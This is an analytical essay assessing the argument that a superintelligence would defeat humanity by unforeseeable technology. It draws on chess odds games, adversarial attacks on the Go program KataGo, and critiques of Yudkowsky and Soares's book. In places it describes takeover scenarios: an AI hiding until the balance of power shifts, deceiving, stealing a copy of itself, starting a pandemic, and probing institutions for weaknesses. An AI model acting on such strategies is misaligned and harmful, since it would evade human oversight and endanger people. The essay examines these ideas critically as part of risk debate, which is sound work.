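# The argument that a superintelligence would win with technologies nobody can foresee

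## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Many people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a machine far more intelligent than any human would defeat humanity if the two came into conflict. When asked how, they often answer that nobody can say, because the machine would use some technology or strategy that people have not thought of. Sceptics reply that no one can test a claim about an unnamed weapon. The dispute has run for about two decades, on blogs and later in books for general readers, and it affects how much danger people see in building such machines.

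Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument in a short TED talk in 2023. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he told the audience that he could not predict how a conflict with a smarter AI would go, just as he could not predict how any of them would lose to the chess program Stockfish, but he could predict who would win. He expected the AI to use "strategies and technologies" that would kill people quickly and reliably, rather than marching robot armies. The host accepted that Yudkowsky could not foresee the details but asked him to describe one or two possibilities anyway. Yudkowsky began by explaining why that is hard, using chess again and the example of sending the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century.

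The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence here is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, including science and strategy. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. The holder could still leave everyone alive.

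Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use a similar definition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the fullest popular statement of the case. A reader's review, *If anyone builds it everyone dies another semi outsider*, quotes the book's more formal version, which treats intelligence as skill at predicting and steering the world. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes a stronger phrase from the book, that a superintelligence would be "smarter than humanity collectively". This is the relevant standard for a conflict, because a mind could outdo every individual scientist and still fall short of all of them working together.

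### Four premises and a conclusion

Defenders of the argument usually present it through comparisons. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence would be far better than people at finding technologies and strategies.
2. Some physically possible technologies that nobody has yet thought of would be decisive against today's world.
3. A superintelligence could find and build one of them with the experiments, materials and time it would have.
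4. People's failure to name such a technology is only weak evidence that there is none.

Conclusion: in a conflict with humanity, a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, even though nobody can now say by what means.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares count inventing new technologies among the abilities that make a machine superintelligent, so a machine that was poor at inventing would not qualify. Someone who disputes this premise has to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, which is reasonable but a different debate.

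Premise 2 is about both physics and the world's defences. Few people would deny that physics permits devices no one has conceived. It is much harder to show that at least one of them would beat everything that states, armies and other AI systems could use against it. The premise also refers to "today's world", but a superintelligence would face the defences that exist when someone builds it, which may be better or worse than today's.

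Premise 3 concerns getting from an idea to a working device. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that machine superintelligences running on existing hardware would probably think at least 10,000 times faster than humans, and that the need for physical experiments would probably not slow them down much. At that speed, a machine would fit about 190 years of thought into a week, but a cell culture that needs a week to grow would still need a week. How much faster thinking would speed up the work therefore depends on how many experiments it requires and how many of them can run at once. Kraus accepts that clever use of simulation and existing data could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that a machine only moderately better than people could easily invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories.

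Premise 4 serves only to block the inference from "nobody can name a decisive technology" to "there probably isn't one". Even if it is true, it gives no reason to believe that such a technology exists. If it is false, the fact that the argument's defenders name no such technology counts heavily against premise 2.

The familiar comparisons support different premises, and treating them as interchangeable causes much confusion. The chess program supports premise 1. It also gives some support to premise 4, since a weak player who cannot name the winning move should still expect to lose. The air conditioner supports premises 2 and 4 because it shows that a device can work by a principle unknown to the people who see it. The comparison with firearms and the Spanish conquests of the Americas supports premise 2 because it concerns weapons that one side had never encountered.

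*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in the magazine The Argument, adds an example from family life. The reviewer writes that small children cannot trick their parents for long because they do not know what gives them away, such as the missing superglue and the glue on their hands. This supports premise 1, but parents also own the house, control the money and are physically stronger, so their planning ability is only part of their advantage.

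None of these comparisons gives much support to premise 3. Chess pieces are already on the board when the game begins, and soldiers who win with firearms use guns that other people designed and made. The evidence for premise 3 has to come from elsewhere, mainly from what AI systems have discovered and how much laboratory work those discoveries took.

### From a rejected story to "We'd Lose"

The argument has a precursor in science fiction. In 1966 Vernor Vinge, a writer who later taught computer science, published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence and a wireless link to a huge database. He thought the important sequel would be about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried to write a story like that and sent it to the editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge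 recounts this in a passage reprinted in the wiki entry *Vinge law*, and concludes that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

To know how a much cleverer character would think, an author would have to be that clever too. Yudkowsky called this rule Vinge's Law and pointed out some ways to cheat. An author can plant useful tools in earlier chapters, choose only puzzles that the hero can solve, or simply declare that a good-sounding idea works, even though many such ideas fail in real life. Anyone who writes a scenario of AI takeover has the same freedom. The machine can use only ideas that the writer can think of, which makes it too weak, but the writer also decides whether each step succeeds, which can make it too strong.

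In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design still better machines. Good's reasoning already contains Premise 1, since it treats invention as one more mental task at which the machine would excel.

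Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity", something deeper that he admitted he could not describe. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. The argument about unspecified technology does not strictly need strong superhumanity. A fast human-like mind with the means to experiment might achieve in a few years what would have taken human science centuries, and people today cannot list the inventions of future centuries.

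In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge called the world after superintelligence appears "intrinsically unknowable". If that were literally true, nobody could know who would win a conflict with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing in blog posts from 2008 that an observer who cannot predict a stronger player's moves can still predict the result. He later called this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. The argument depends on this step, because not knowing what means a superintelligence would use is not by itself a reason to expect either side to win.

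In *More Was Possible*, a critical review from September 2025, Collier dates most of the basic MIRI case to writings from 2005 to 2008. That case included an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself so fast that a single system soon exceeds all humans combined. Yudkowsky debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. Their later book collects the posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky.

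Collier thinks the case for near-certain doom still needs a sudden leap of this kind. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments do not depend on one. Collier's point is a strong one on the narrower question of unspecified technology. If many AI systems advance together over several years, none need be far ahead, and the others may find the same technologies or defences against them. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those other systems on their side. That may be right, but it is a claim about what the other systems would want, and none of the four premises supports it.

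Bostrom's book brought the discussion to a wider academic audience. One chapter describes what he called cognitive superpowers, including technology research, strategy, hacking and persuasion, so invention was only one of the routes to dominance he considered. The chapter opens with the claim that humans owe their dominant position to a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals have. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group, pairs this claim with an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

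Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of their book, where they compare humanity facing a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus reports that they are confident because a superintelligence could draw on areas of science that humans don't yet understand, think thousands of times faster than people, hold far more in memory and copy itself in minutes. Only the first of these reasons involves an unspecified technology, and the others would help a superintelligence even if it had only weapons we already know.

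*Resources for Chapter 6* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists questions that the chapter takes up, including whether the technology it describes is impossible science fiction and whether a decisive lead would take a long time to develop. The chapter therefore anticipates challenges to premises 2 and 3.

They also rely partly on technology that people can foresee. They concede on the website that a scientist in 1850 would have had a very hard time guessing the inventions of the next hundred years but would not have been "totally helpless". They name one candidate, machinery on the scale of molecules, and point to algae as proof that microscopic, solar-powered, self-copying factories can exist. They think biology sets only a lower bound on what such machinery could do, and that a capable designer could go well beyond it. This is a better argument than an appeal to unnamed means, because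 a chemist can examine it and say where it fails. It still leaves unclear how much the unnamed means are supposed to add.

The book's later chapters tell a story in which an AI steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually builds molecular machines. Another page of the site, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, says that the exact technologies are hard to predict, but that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would work close to the limits of physics. The authors reason about chess in the same way, with confidence about who will win but little about the moves. But a superintelligence could eventually approach the physical limits through slow, visible progress, and premise 3 is about what a machine could build before anyone stopped it.

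### A strong form and a modest form

Writers state the conclusion in a strong form and a weaker one. In the strong form, a superintelligence opposed to humanity would almost certainly win, by means that nobody can specify. Yudkowsky came close to this in TIME in March 2023, when he wrote that the likely result of facing an opposed superhuman intelligence is "a total loss" and that the 11th century trying to fight the 21st is a valid metaphor.

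In the modest form of the argument, unknown technologies add to the risk from known ones but aren't needed to establish it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that fast AI progress could bring, then adds technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated.

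A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let K stand for the case in which means that people can already name would be enough for the AI to win, and U for the case in which some unspecified technology would be enough. Then:

P(win) = P(K) + P(not K) × P(U, given not K)

The modest form requires only that the second term be large enough to matter, but the strong form requires the whole sum to be close to 1. If P(K) is small, nearly all of that sum has to come from the unspecified technology, which requires great confidence in each of premises 1 to 3. A person who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, ends up at about 73 per cent for all three. Reaching 95 per cent would require a little over 98 per cent for each.

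Some people who expect humanity to lose rely mainly on the first term. *Book Review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a long and sympathetic review on the forum LessWrong, agrees that AIs would invent things people are not considering, but says a superintelligence would get what it wants even without them. The reviewer's only change to the claim in the book's title is to add "probably". For someone with this view, the unspecified technology is nearly redundant. It matters most to people who find the named pathways weak and still expect defeat, and a sceptic can most fairly ask those people for more justification.

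### Winning and wanting to fight

Both forms concern what would happen in a conflict, and neither gives a reason to expect one. In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky predicts total loss for humanity against an intelligence opposed to it. He gives a separate argument for expecting that opposition, based on the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.

Critics of the 2025 book have separated its claims. Kraus considers three questions unsettled: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before a superintelligence exists. The reviewer for The Argument accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no particular wish to keep people alive could destroy them, but is unsure whether its makers could give it better wishes. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects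 more broadly to the thesis that researchers will build such machines and the machines will kill everyone, complaining that the book supports an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments. A reader could agree with the complaint about motives and still accept every premise about power.

The claim about power would matter even if no AI had goals of its own. The Forethought paper lists takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by an AI. If the four premises are true, a government or company with an obedient superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage by the same unknown means.

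## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess program built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, and they could not say in advance which moves the program would choose. These facts are connected, because anyone who could work out each of Deep Blue's moves in time could have beaten Kasparov by playing them.

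*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, for which Yudkowsky wrote, gives the general rule that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any field too complicated for perfect play. The rule does not cover simple games such as tic-tac-toe, which a child who has learned the best moves plays as well as any machine.

A reader of the entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by running its calculations on paper. This is true, but it would take far too long to be useful during a game. Vinge's principle is about what people can foresee with their own judgement in the time available, so it applies to a mind that is merely much faster than ours as well as to one that thinks in deeper ways.

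The principle rules out only guessing a stronger player's moves correctly every time. A weak player can still often guess that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a piece or move a king out of danger. The principle also can't be used to predict who will win, and the argument about unspecified technology needs that prediction.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Such a forecast is part of Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer is unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will reach its goal. In chess, for example, an observer may be able to predict the winner without foreseeing the moves, even though the moves determine the result.

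A thought experiment shows that the same predictions about an opponent's moves can go with different predictions about who will win. Suppose an amateur is playing Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, writes down a probability for every legal move. An amateur with no idea how White will open could give each of the 20 legal moves 5 per cent. Now suppose Deep Blue is replaced with RandomBlue, a machine that picks each move by a lottery using the amateur's own probabilities. If the amateur gave a certain knight move 30 per cent, RandomBlue has a 30 per cent chance of playing it. On any single turn, the amateur has the same expectations about both opponents' moves, yet should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

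The two machines choose their moves differently. Suppose the amateur gives a 70 per cent chance to move A, which looks good, 25 per cent to move B, which looks mediocre, and 5 per cent to move C, which looks like a blunder. If Deep Blue plays C, it has compared all three and C came out best, so the amateur has probably misjudged the position. If RandomBlue plays C, it has picked the move by lottery, and C is probably as bad as it looks.

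The amateur's chance of winning is a sum over the possible moves:

P(win) = P(A) × P(win after A) + P(B) × P(win after B) + P(C) × P(win after C)

The probabilities of the moves are the same for both machines, but the amateur's chance of winning after each move differs. With invented figures, the amateur might have a 60, 75 and 98 per cent chance of beating RandomBlue after A, B and C, or about 66 per cent overall. Against Deep Blue, the chance might be 1 per cent after every move and overall. RandomBlue's risk of blundering also accumulates over a game. A machine that blunders on 5 per cent of its turns has an 87 per cent chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves.

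A surprising move from a stronger player is a bad sign for the opponent. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake to commentators, and it went on to win. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why on the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rules of chess determine everything that could follow from a position, but no player can work it all out. A stronger player knows more of these consequences, and a surprising move reveals one that the weaker player missed.

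This reasoning works only if the amateur already knows which machine is playing. The amateur is confident because they know Deep Blue beats strong players. A strong machine and a weak one are equally likely to make a strange move, so someone who saw an unknown machine make a baffling move would have no reason, from that alone, to think it was brilliant.

### Why the forecast works in chess

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of forecast about AIs that act in the real world. In chess, the forecast depends on a known goal, a long record of wins, a game decided by skill and a fair start. Each of these conditions looks different in a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence.

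A chess program's goal is known to be checkmate. A forecast about a conflict between an AI and humanity already assumes that the AI opposes humanity, so the AI's goal causes little trouble for the forecast. But an AI could reach its goal without defeating anyone. A reader commenting on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an essay by the blogger titotal, observed that a clever party with few resources would make alliances, cooperate, deceive, hide and gather strength in secret rather than fight openly. Such an AI might get most of what it wanted through a bargain, without ever gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

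No superintelligence has ever fought humanity, so the argument can't rely on a record of wins as it can in chess. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the program's rating at 3700, against a human record of 2882, and ratings like these summarise a great many games. Stockfish's wins show both that it is highly skilled and that this much skill is enough to win. A superintelligence is highly skilled by definition, but the definition doesn't establish that its skill would be enough to defeat humanity.

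Skill decides chess to an unusual degree because there are no dice and both players see the whole board. They also start with the same pieces, whereas in a conflict with an AI, people would start with the armies, the power stations and probably the buildings that house the AI's computers.

### Putting a number on a bad start

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns a difference in rating into a forecast. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

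expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players can each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. Stockfish's lead over the human record is a little more than 800, so the best human player in history could expect about one point from a hundred games. That point, according to the essay on Stockfish, would almost certainly come from two draws.

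Now let the stronger player start from a worse position, and let H stand for the size of that handicap in rating points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D − H)/400))

With D = 800 and H = 1000, the stronger player's expected score falls to 0.24, making them a clear underdog even though their skill hasn't changed. These numbers are illustrative, and the effect of a handicap depends on how skilled the players are. A missing queen normally decides a game between two grandmasters, but it may not matter much between two beginners, who will both lose several pieces by accident.

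For a superintelligence to win, D has to be larger than H, not just large, and nobody has measured either for a conflict between an AI and humanity. Even someone who is certain about D should be less confident of the outcome if they are unsure about H. For example, someone who thinks D − H is equally likely to be +800 or −200 should expect a score of about 0.62, far below the near-certainty that the strong form of the argument requires.

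### Engines that start a piece down

Chess players have a custom called giving odds, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. This comes close to measuring H.

titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, tried this against Stockfish. In an ordinary game, according to *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, the estimated chance of winning was 1 in 1.3 million, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 rating points. With Stockfish starting a rook down, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. With its queen missing, Stockfish could no longer win reliably. titotal used this result against the view that a superintelligence would be clever enough to overcome any shortage of resources.

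Several readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses the move that would work best against a player as good as itself, so it avoids risky tricks that would fool an amateur. One reader compared Stockfish to an AI that never sends a dangerous recipe to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and would see through the plan.

Developers connected with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have since built bots designed to play at a disadvantage. Lichess, the website that hosts their games, says these bots try to exploit the way people play. They refuse to exchange pieces even when this makes their position objectively worse. Sadler, a grandmaster who has studied the program, adds that it often has to accept an even larger deficit, for example by giving up more pawns, to create winning chances.

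The specialised training made a large difference. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an early Leela bot that started without a knight, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. That December a bot with a network trained for odds games played Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives both results. The specialised network had also beaten the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match of longer games, with 14 wins, two losses and two draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) notes that no program had yet won an official match against a grandmaster at that handicap and speed.

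People did much better when they had more time to think. In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, played nine games against the knight-odds bot with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. He drew one and lost eight. That month Joel Benjamin, a former US champion with a much lower rating, had an hour per game and won his match with two wins, one loss and five draws. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, reported both results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). After Benjamin's first three games, the operators let the bot search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it outscored him in the remaining games.

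The bots can give up more than a knight and still win. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost to the knight-odds bot by 14 to 2. He expected a rook to make a bigger difference but lost that match too, by 9.5 to 4.5, as Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew in still faster games against a bot without a queen. In a longer run of one-minute games against players with very high online ratings, the queen-odds bot won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. That is a score of 0.81, which corresponds to a D − H of about +256 under the Elo formula.

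A tournament in November 2025 tested the bots under slower and stricter conditions. Players ranging from strong amateurs to international masters, the rank below grandmaster, had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. The bot played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. Every human winner scored at least 97 per cent on a computer measure of accuracy. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares these games with three-minute games against some of the world's best players. The bot performed at a level of 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones, so the missing rook lowered its performance by about 600 points more when people had time to think.

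In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a high online rating who could outscore a bot that started without its queen, while the player started without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player and one extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, outscored the bot, 20 to 14. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman says he is sure the bot would do noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock.

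Skill thus made up for much bigger deficits than titotal's games had suggested, once developers had trained a program to play people from a disadvantage. This supports the argument's defenders, since an AI in conflict with humanity would presumably take human weaknesses into account. But the bots had played a million games by December 2025, and they could lose any of them without consequence. A superintelligence trying to overcome humanity would be doing it for the first time, and people might shut it down if it failed.

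The clock probably favours the machine outside chess. A chess program has to wait for its opponent to move, but an AI in a real conflict does not have to take turns. One of titotal's readers suggested that a fast AI might make a thousand moves for every human one. That is plausible for writing messages or breaking into computers, but much less so for building a factory.

Even so, we can't infer from the odds games how large humanity's starting advantage would be. Another commenter remarked that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm. A clever AI would try to avoid that situation by hiding until the balance of power had shifted in its favor. Whether it could would depend on how closely people were watching it and how many resources it could gather unnoticed.

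### Limits on what skill can do

Extra intelligence soon stops helping in tic-tac-toe, because two players who know the best moves always draw. A superintelligence would score exactly half against a child who had learned those moves. The Elo formula has no such ceiling, because the rating difference D can grow without limit, so it would give false forecasts for a game like this.

Chess may have a ceiling too, though a much higher one. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, and the best programs draw with each other very often. If so, a player above a certain level could draw against any opponent. Human players are far below that level, as their results against Stockfish show.

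Stockfish's skill is also useless in some positions. In a fortress, one side has extra pieces but no way to break through. Stockfish may calculate that it is winning, while a person can see that the game is a draw. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses this to argue that an AI could defeat people without surpassing them at everything. That seems right, but a fortress also holds against an attacker of any strength, and the defender only has to shuffle a king back and forth. If human society had defences like this, or could build them, a superintelligence would need a way around them, and premise 2 assumes that one exists.

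Chance limits skill in a different way, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrated with pinball. In its example, three round bumpers sit on a flat, frictionless board, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and a gap L of 5 centimetres between them. The aim is to keep a ball bouncing among the bumpers for as long as possible. Two balls that set off side by side, a tiny distance apart, hit the first bumper at slightly different points, and its curve sends them in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next bumper, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

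After N bounces, the original difference has therefore grown by a factor of at least 5^N. If it began at 10^(−10) metres, about the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so one ball could hit a bumper in the centre while the other missed it completely. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing a ball more precisely than that initial difference, however much thought they give it. A player who can aim to within a millimetre loses control after about two bounces, and aiming ten million times more precisely adds only ten more.

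Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball on the flippers and shooting it up ramps, where its path is predictable. A superintelligence could similarly choose plans that do not depend on long chains of exact predictions, then watch what happens and correct its course. A commenter on titotal's essay argued that controlling the weather might take fewer resources than forecasting it a year ahead, because the forecast would need such precise knowledge.

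The same commenter argued that in an uncertain world greater intelligence helps only on average and over a long time, so it might not decide a single contest such as a struggle for world domination. This objection has some force against plans that depend on a particular politician's decision or the course of one battle, but less against plans that depend on a new technology. Engineers design engines and guns to behave the same way every time, and a reliable device would remove much of the uncertainty for its owner.

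### A superhuman program that loses to weak ones

Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, so a player who loses to amateurs should have almost no chance against a champion. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception, a Go program that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The program was trained only to beat KataGo. Most Go programs learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond in any position.

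Training the attacking program took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo used ten million steps of search for each move, the program still won 72 per cent.

The attacking program beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo fails to notice in time. The program does not play good Go, and amateurs can beat it. The researchers first found a cruder trick, which led KataGo to end the game while it was behind on points, and they discovered the ring attack after blocking that trick. The ring attack also worked against other leading Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

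KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to the program's training, and it learned to defend well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defence held against new attackers. One beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games by getting it to give away stones, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Another used a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched far more than it needed to for superhuman play.

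The researchers also tried two other defences. First, they trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could handle almost every attack it had met before, but a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power beat it in 81 per cent of games. That attacker won only 4 per cent when the defender searched eight times as much, although a different attacker still won 42 per cent when the defender searched far more deeply. Second, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network, which lost 78 per cent of games to the same kind of attack. As of 2024, the defences had made attacks harder but had not removed the weakness.

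These results undermine the idea that a player who is superior enough must always win. They are less encouraging for humanity than they appear, because the attackers had the unusual advantage of playing as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. AI companies have copies of the systems they train, and could search them for similar weaknesses before any conflict began. During a conflict, though, a superintelligence that recognised a trick could change its behaviour. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little effort compared with finding it.

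Humanity could also end up in KataGo's place, because human institutions change slowly and mostly work in public, so an AI could study them at length and look for weaknesses. One of titotal's readers thought that central banks and governments would be fairly easy to bring down, because they have never faced an inhuman opponent that simply wanted to destroy them. The reader cited Operation Bernhard, a German scheme in the Second World War to forge British banknotes. Another reader replied that the authorities could have used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth and then issued more secure notes. People can change their rules after an attack, much as KataGo's developer changed its training, but only if the first attack leaves them able to.

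### More ways to win than a board allows

Defenders of the argument respond to the limits found in games by arguing that the world offers many more ways to win than a board does. Yudkowsky has illustrated this with a chess game between two people in a room. A player could choose moves likely to fool this particular opponent, offer a bribe, drug the opponent, switch the pieces when nobody is looking or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat. Someone who studied only the rules of chess would foresee almost none of this.

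Yudkowsky calls a field a rich domain when it is too large and irregular for people to search fully and they cannot easily use its known rules to work out the limits of what someone could achieve in it. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Chess on paper is too large to search fully, but its rules still guarantee some things, such as that a bishop will never leave squares of the colour it started on. He thinks almost all real problems are rich, or might be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world interact with many others.

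This is a good answer to the worry about skill ceilings. People have not run out of better strategies and inventions to find, so a more intelligent mind would have plenty of room to do better than they have. One of titotal's readers compared humans in the real world to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets half the rules.

The richness of the world does less to answer the worry about an unfair start, because it gives people more options too. They can cut the power, destroy a data centre or get help from other AI systems. It also makes forecasts less reliable. Stockfish's past wins are good evidence about its next game because the rules stay the same and no opponent can win by unplugging it. In a conflict without fixed rules, a record of success at other tasks is weaker evidence. The world's richness is a reason to expect that a superintelligence would have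 winning options people have missed, but it also makes it harder to judge whether the AI would find one before people stopped it.

Yudkowsky adds that people might not recognize some of these options as winning ones even after hearing them described. He calls this possibility strong uncontainability.

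## Technologies people would not recognise even from a description

A chess player who loses to a surprising move can replay the game and see why the move worked, because both players knew the rules. Yudkowsky thinks people could not check some technologies in this way. He imagines someone in the 10th century wondering how people in the 20th might cool a house. This person could suggest sensible answers, such as building somewhere cooler or running water from a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, or expect one to work even if they had the exact blueprint.

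An air conditioner's compressor squeezes a gas, which makes it hot. The gas flows through a coil outdoors, where it gives off heat and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates and becomes very cold. It absorbs heat from the room and returns to the compressor as a gas. To understand the blueprint, a 10th-century reader would have to know that squeezing a gas heats it, that an evaporating liquid absorbs heat and that electricity can drive a motor. They might have learned about evaporative cooling from having wet skin on a windy day, but they would have learned nothing about electric motors from daily life.

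This is a case of strong uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable if an observer who is told some of its strategies would still need to learn further facts before expecting them to work. In ordinary uncontainability, the observer just fails to think of the strategy. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that this doesn't require a superior mind. A program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them by searching options they rarely consider.

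The example has limits. The 10th-century reader would not recognise the air conditioner from its blueprint, but would after a minute in front of a working one. We also know that this blueprint works, which the reader would not. Designs for perpetual motion machines would have looked just as baffling, and a reader who dismissed every baffling design would usually have been right. Nobody in the 10th century could have built an air conditioner, since they had no electricity supply and no suitable refrigerant gas.

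### Four grades of unforeseeable technology

People call technologies unforeseeable for different reasons, so it helps to sort them into four grades by how far they are from present knowledge.

1. **A better version of a known technology.** Drones the size of small insects already exist, and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests on its website that a superintelligence could probably make them much smaller.
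2. **A new combination of known effects.** Satellite navigation joined rockets, radio and atomic clocks. An engineer who understood all three could have checked the plan on paper.
3. **A new use of known laws in a poorly understood system.** In the 1840s, doctors and dentists showed that patients who breathed ether vapour could sleep through surgery. This breaks no law of chemistry, but nobody could have worked it out from those laws, and scientists still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work.
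4. **A technology based on unknown laws.** A nuclear reactor would have belonged here in 1850, when nobody knew that atoms had nuclei.

The air conditioner depends on physical laws that a 10th-century reader did not know, so it is a good guide to our own position only if we too are ignorant of laws that matter for technology. Ether is a better comparison for anyone who thinks physicists now know most of those laws, because it shows that a description can be unconvincing even when the laws are not in doubt.

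Premise 2 requires only that some technology nobody has thought of would be decisive. A better version of a known weapon hardly counts, since people can already name it, although they may badly underestimate how good it could become. A new combination of effects does count. If engineers had a list of 1,000 useful effects, they could choose two in 499,500 ways, three in about 166 million ways and four in about 41 billion ways. People could never examine them all. Nearly all would be useless, though, and their number does not show that even one would defeat every army in the world.

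The argument therefore does not need strong uncontainability. The speculative technologies in the final part of Yudkowsky and Soares's story would also work by laws that physicists already know. They include artificial versions of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, along with quantum computers and reactors that fuse hydrogen taken from stars.

The grade matters more for premise 4, which says that people's failure to name a decisive technology is only weak evidence against one. Military researchers have long looked for useful combinations of known effects, and they would recognise a good one. Their failure to find a decisive combination is some evidence against one, though they have tried only a tiny share of the possibilities. Such failure is weaker evidence for a poorly understood system such as the brain, because an expert could hear the right idea and reject it. Someone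 may already have proposed a decisive technology of this kind and failed to convince anybody.

### Why nobody can predict an invention in detail

Two philosophers have argued that failing to foresee inventions is unavoidable. Karl Popper did so in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book attacking the idea that history follows laws that let scholars predict its course. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface, Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that because nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow, nobody can predict the course of history.

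The argument depends on the second step. Popper thought it nearly obvious that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who anticipated it would know it today. He accepted that this was not a proof. In a later book he offered one, meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

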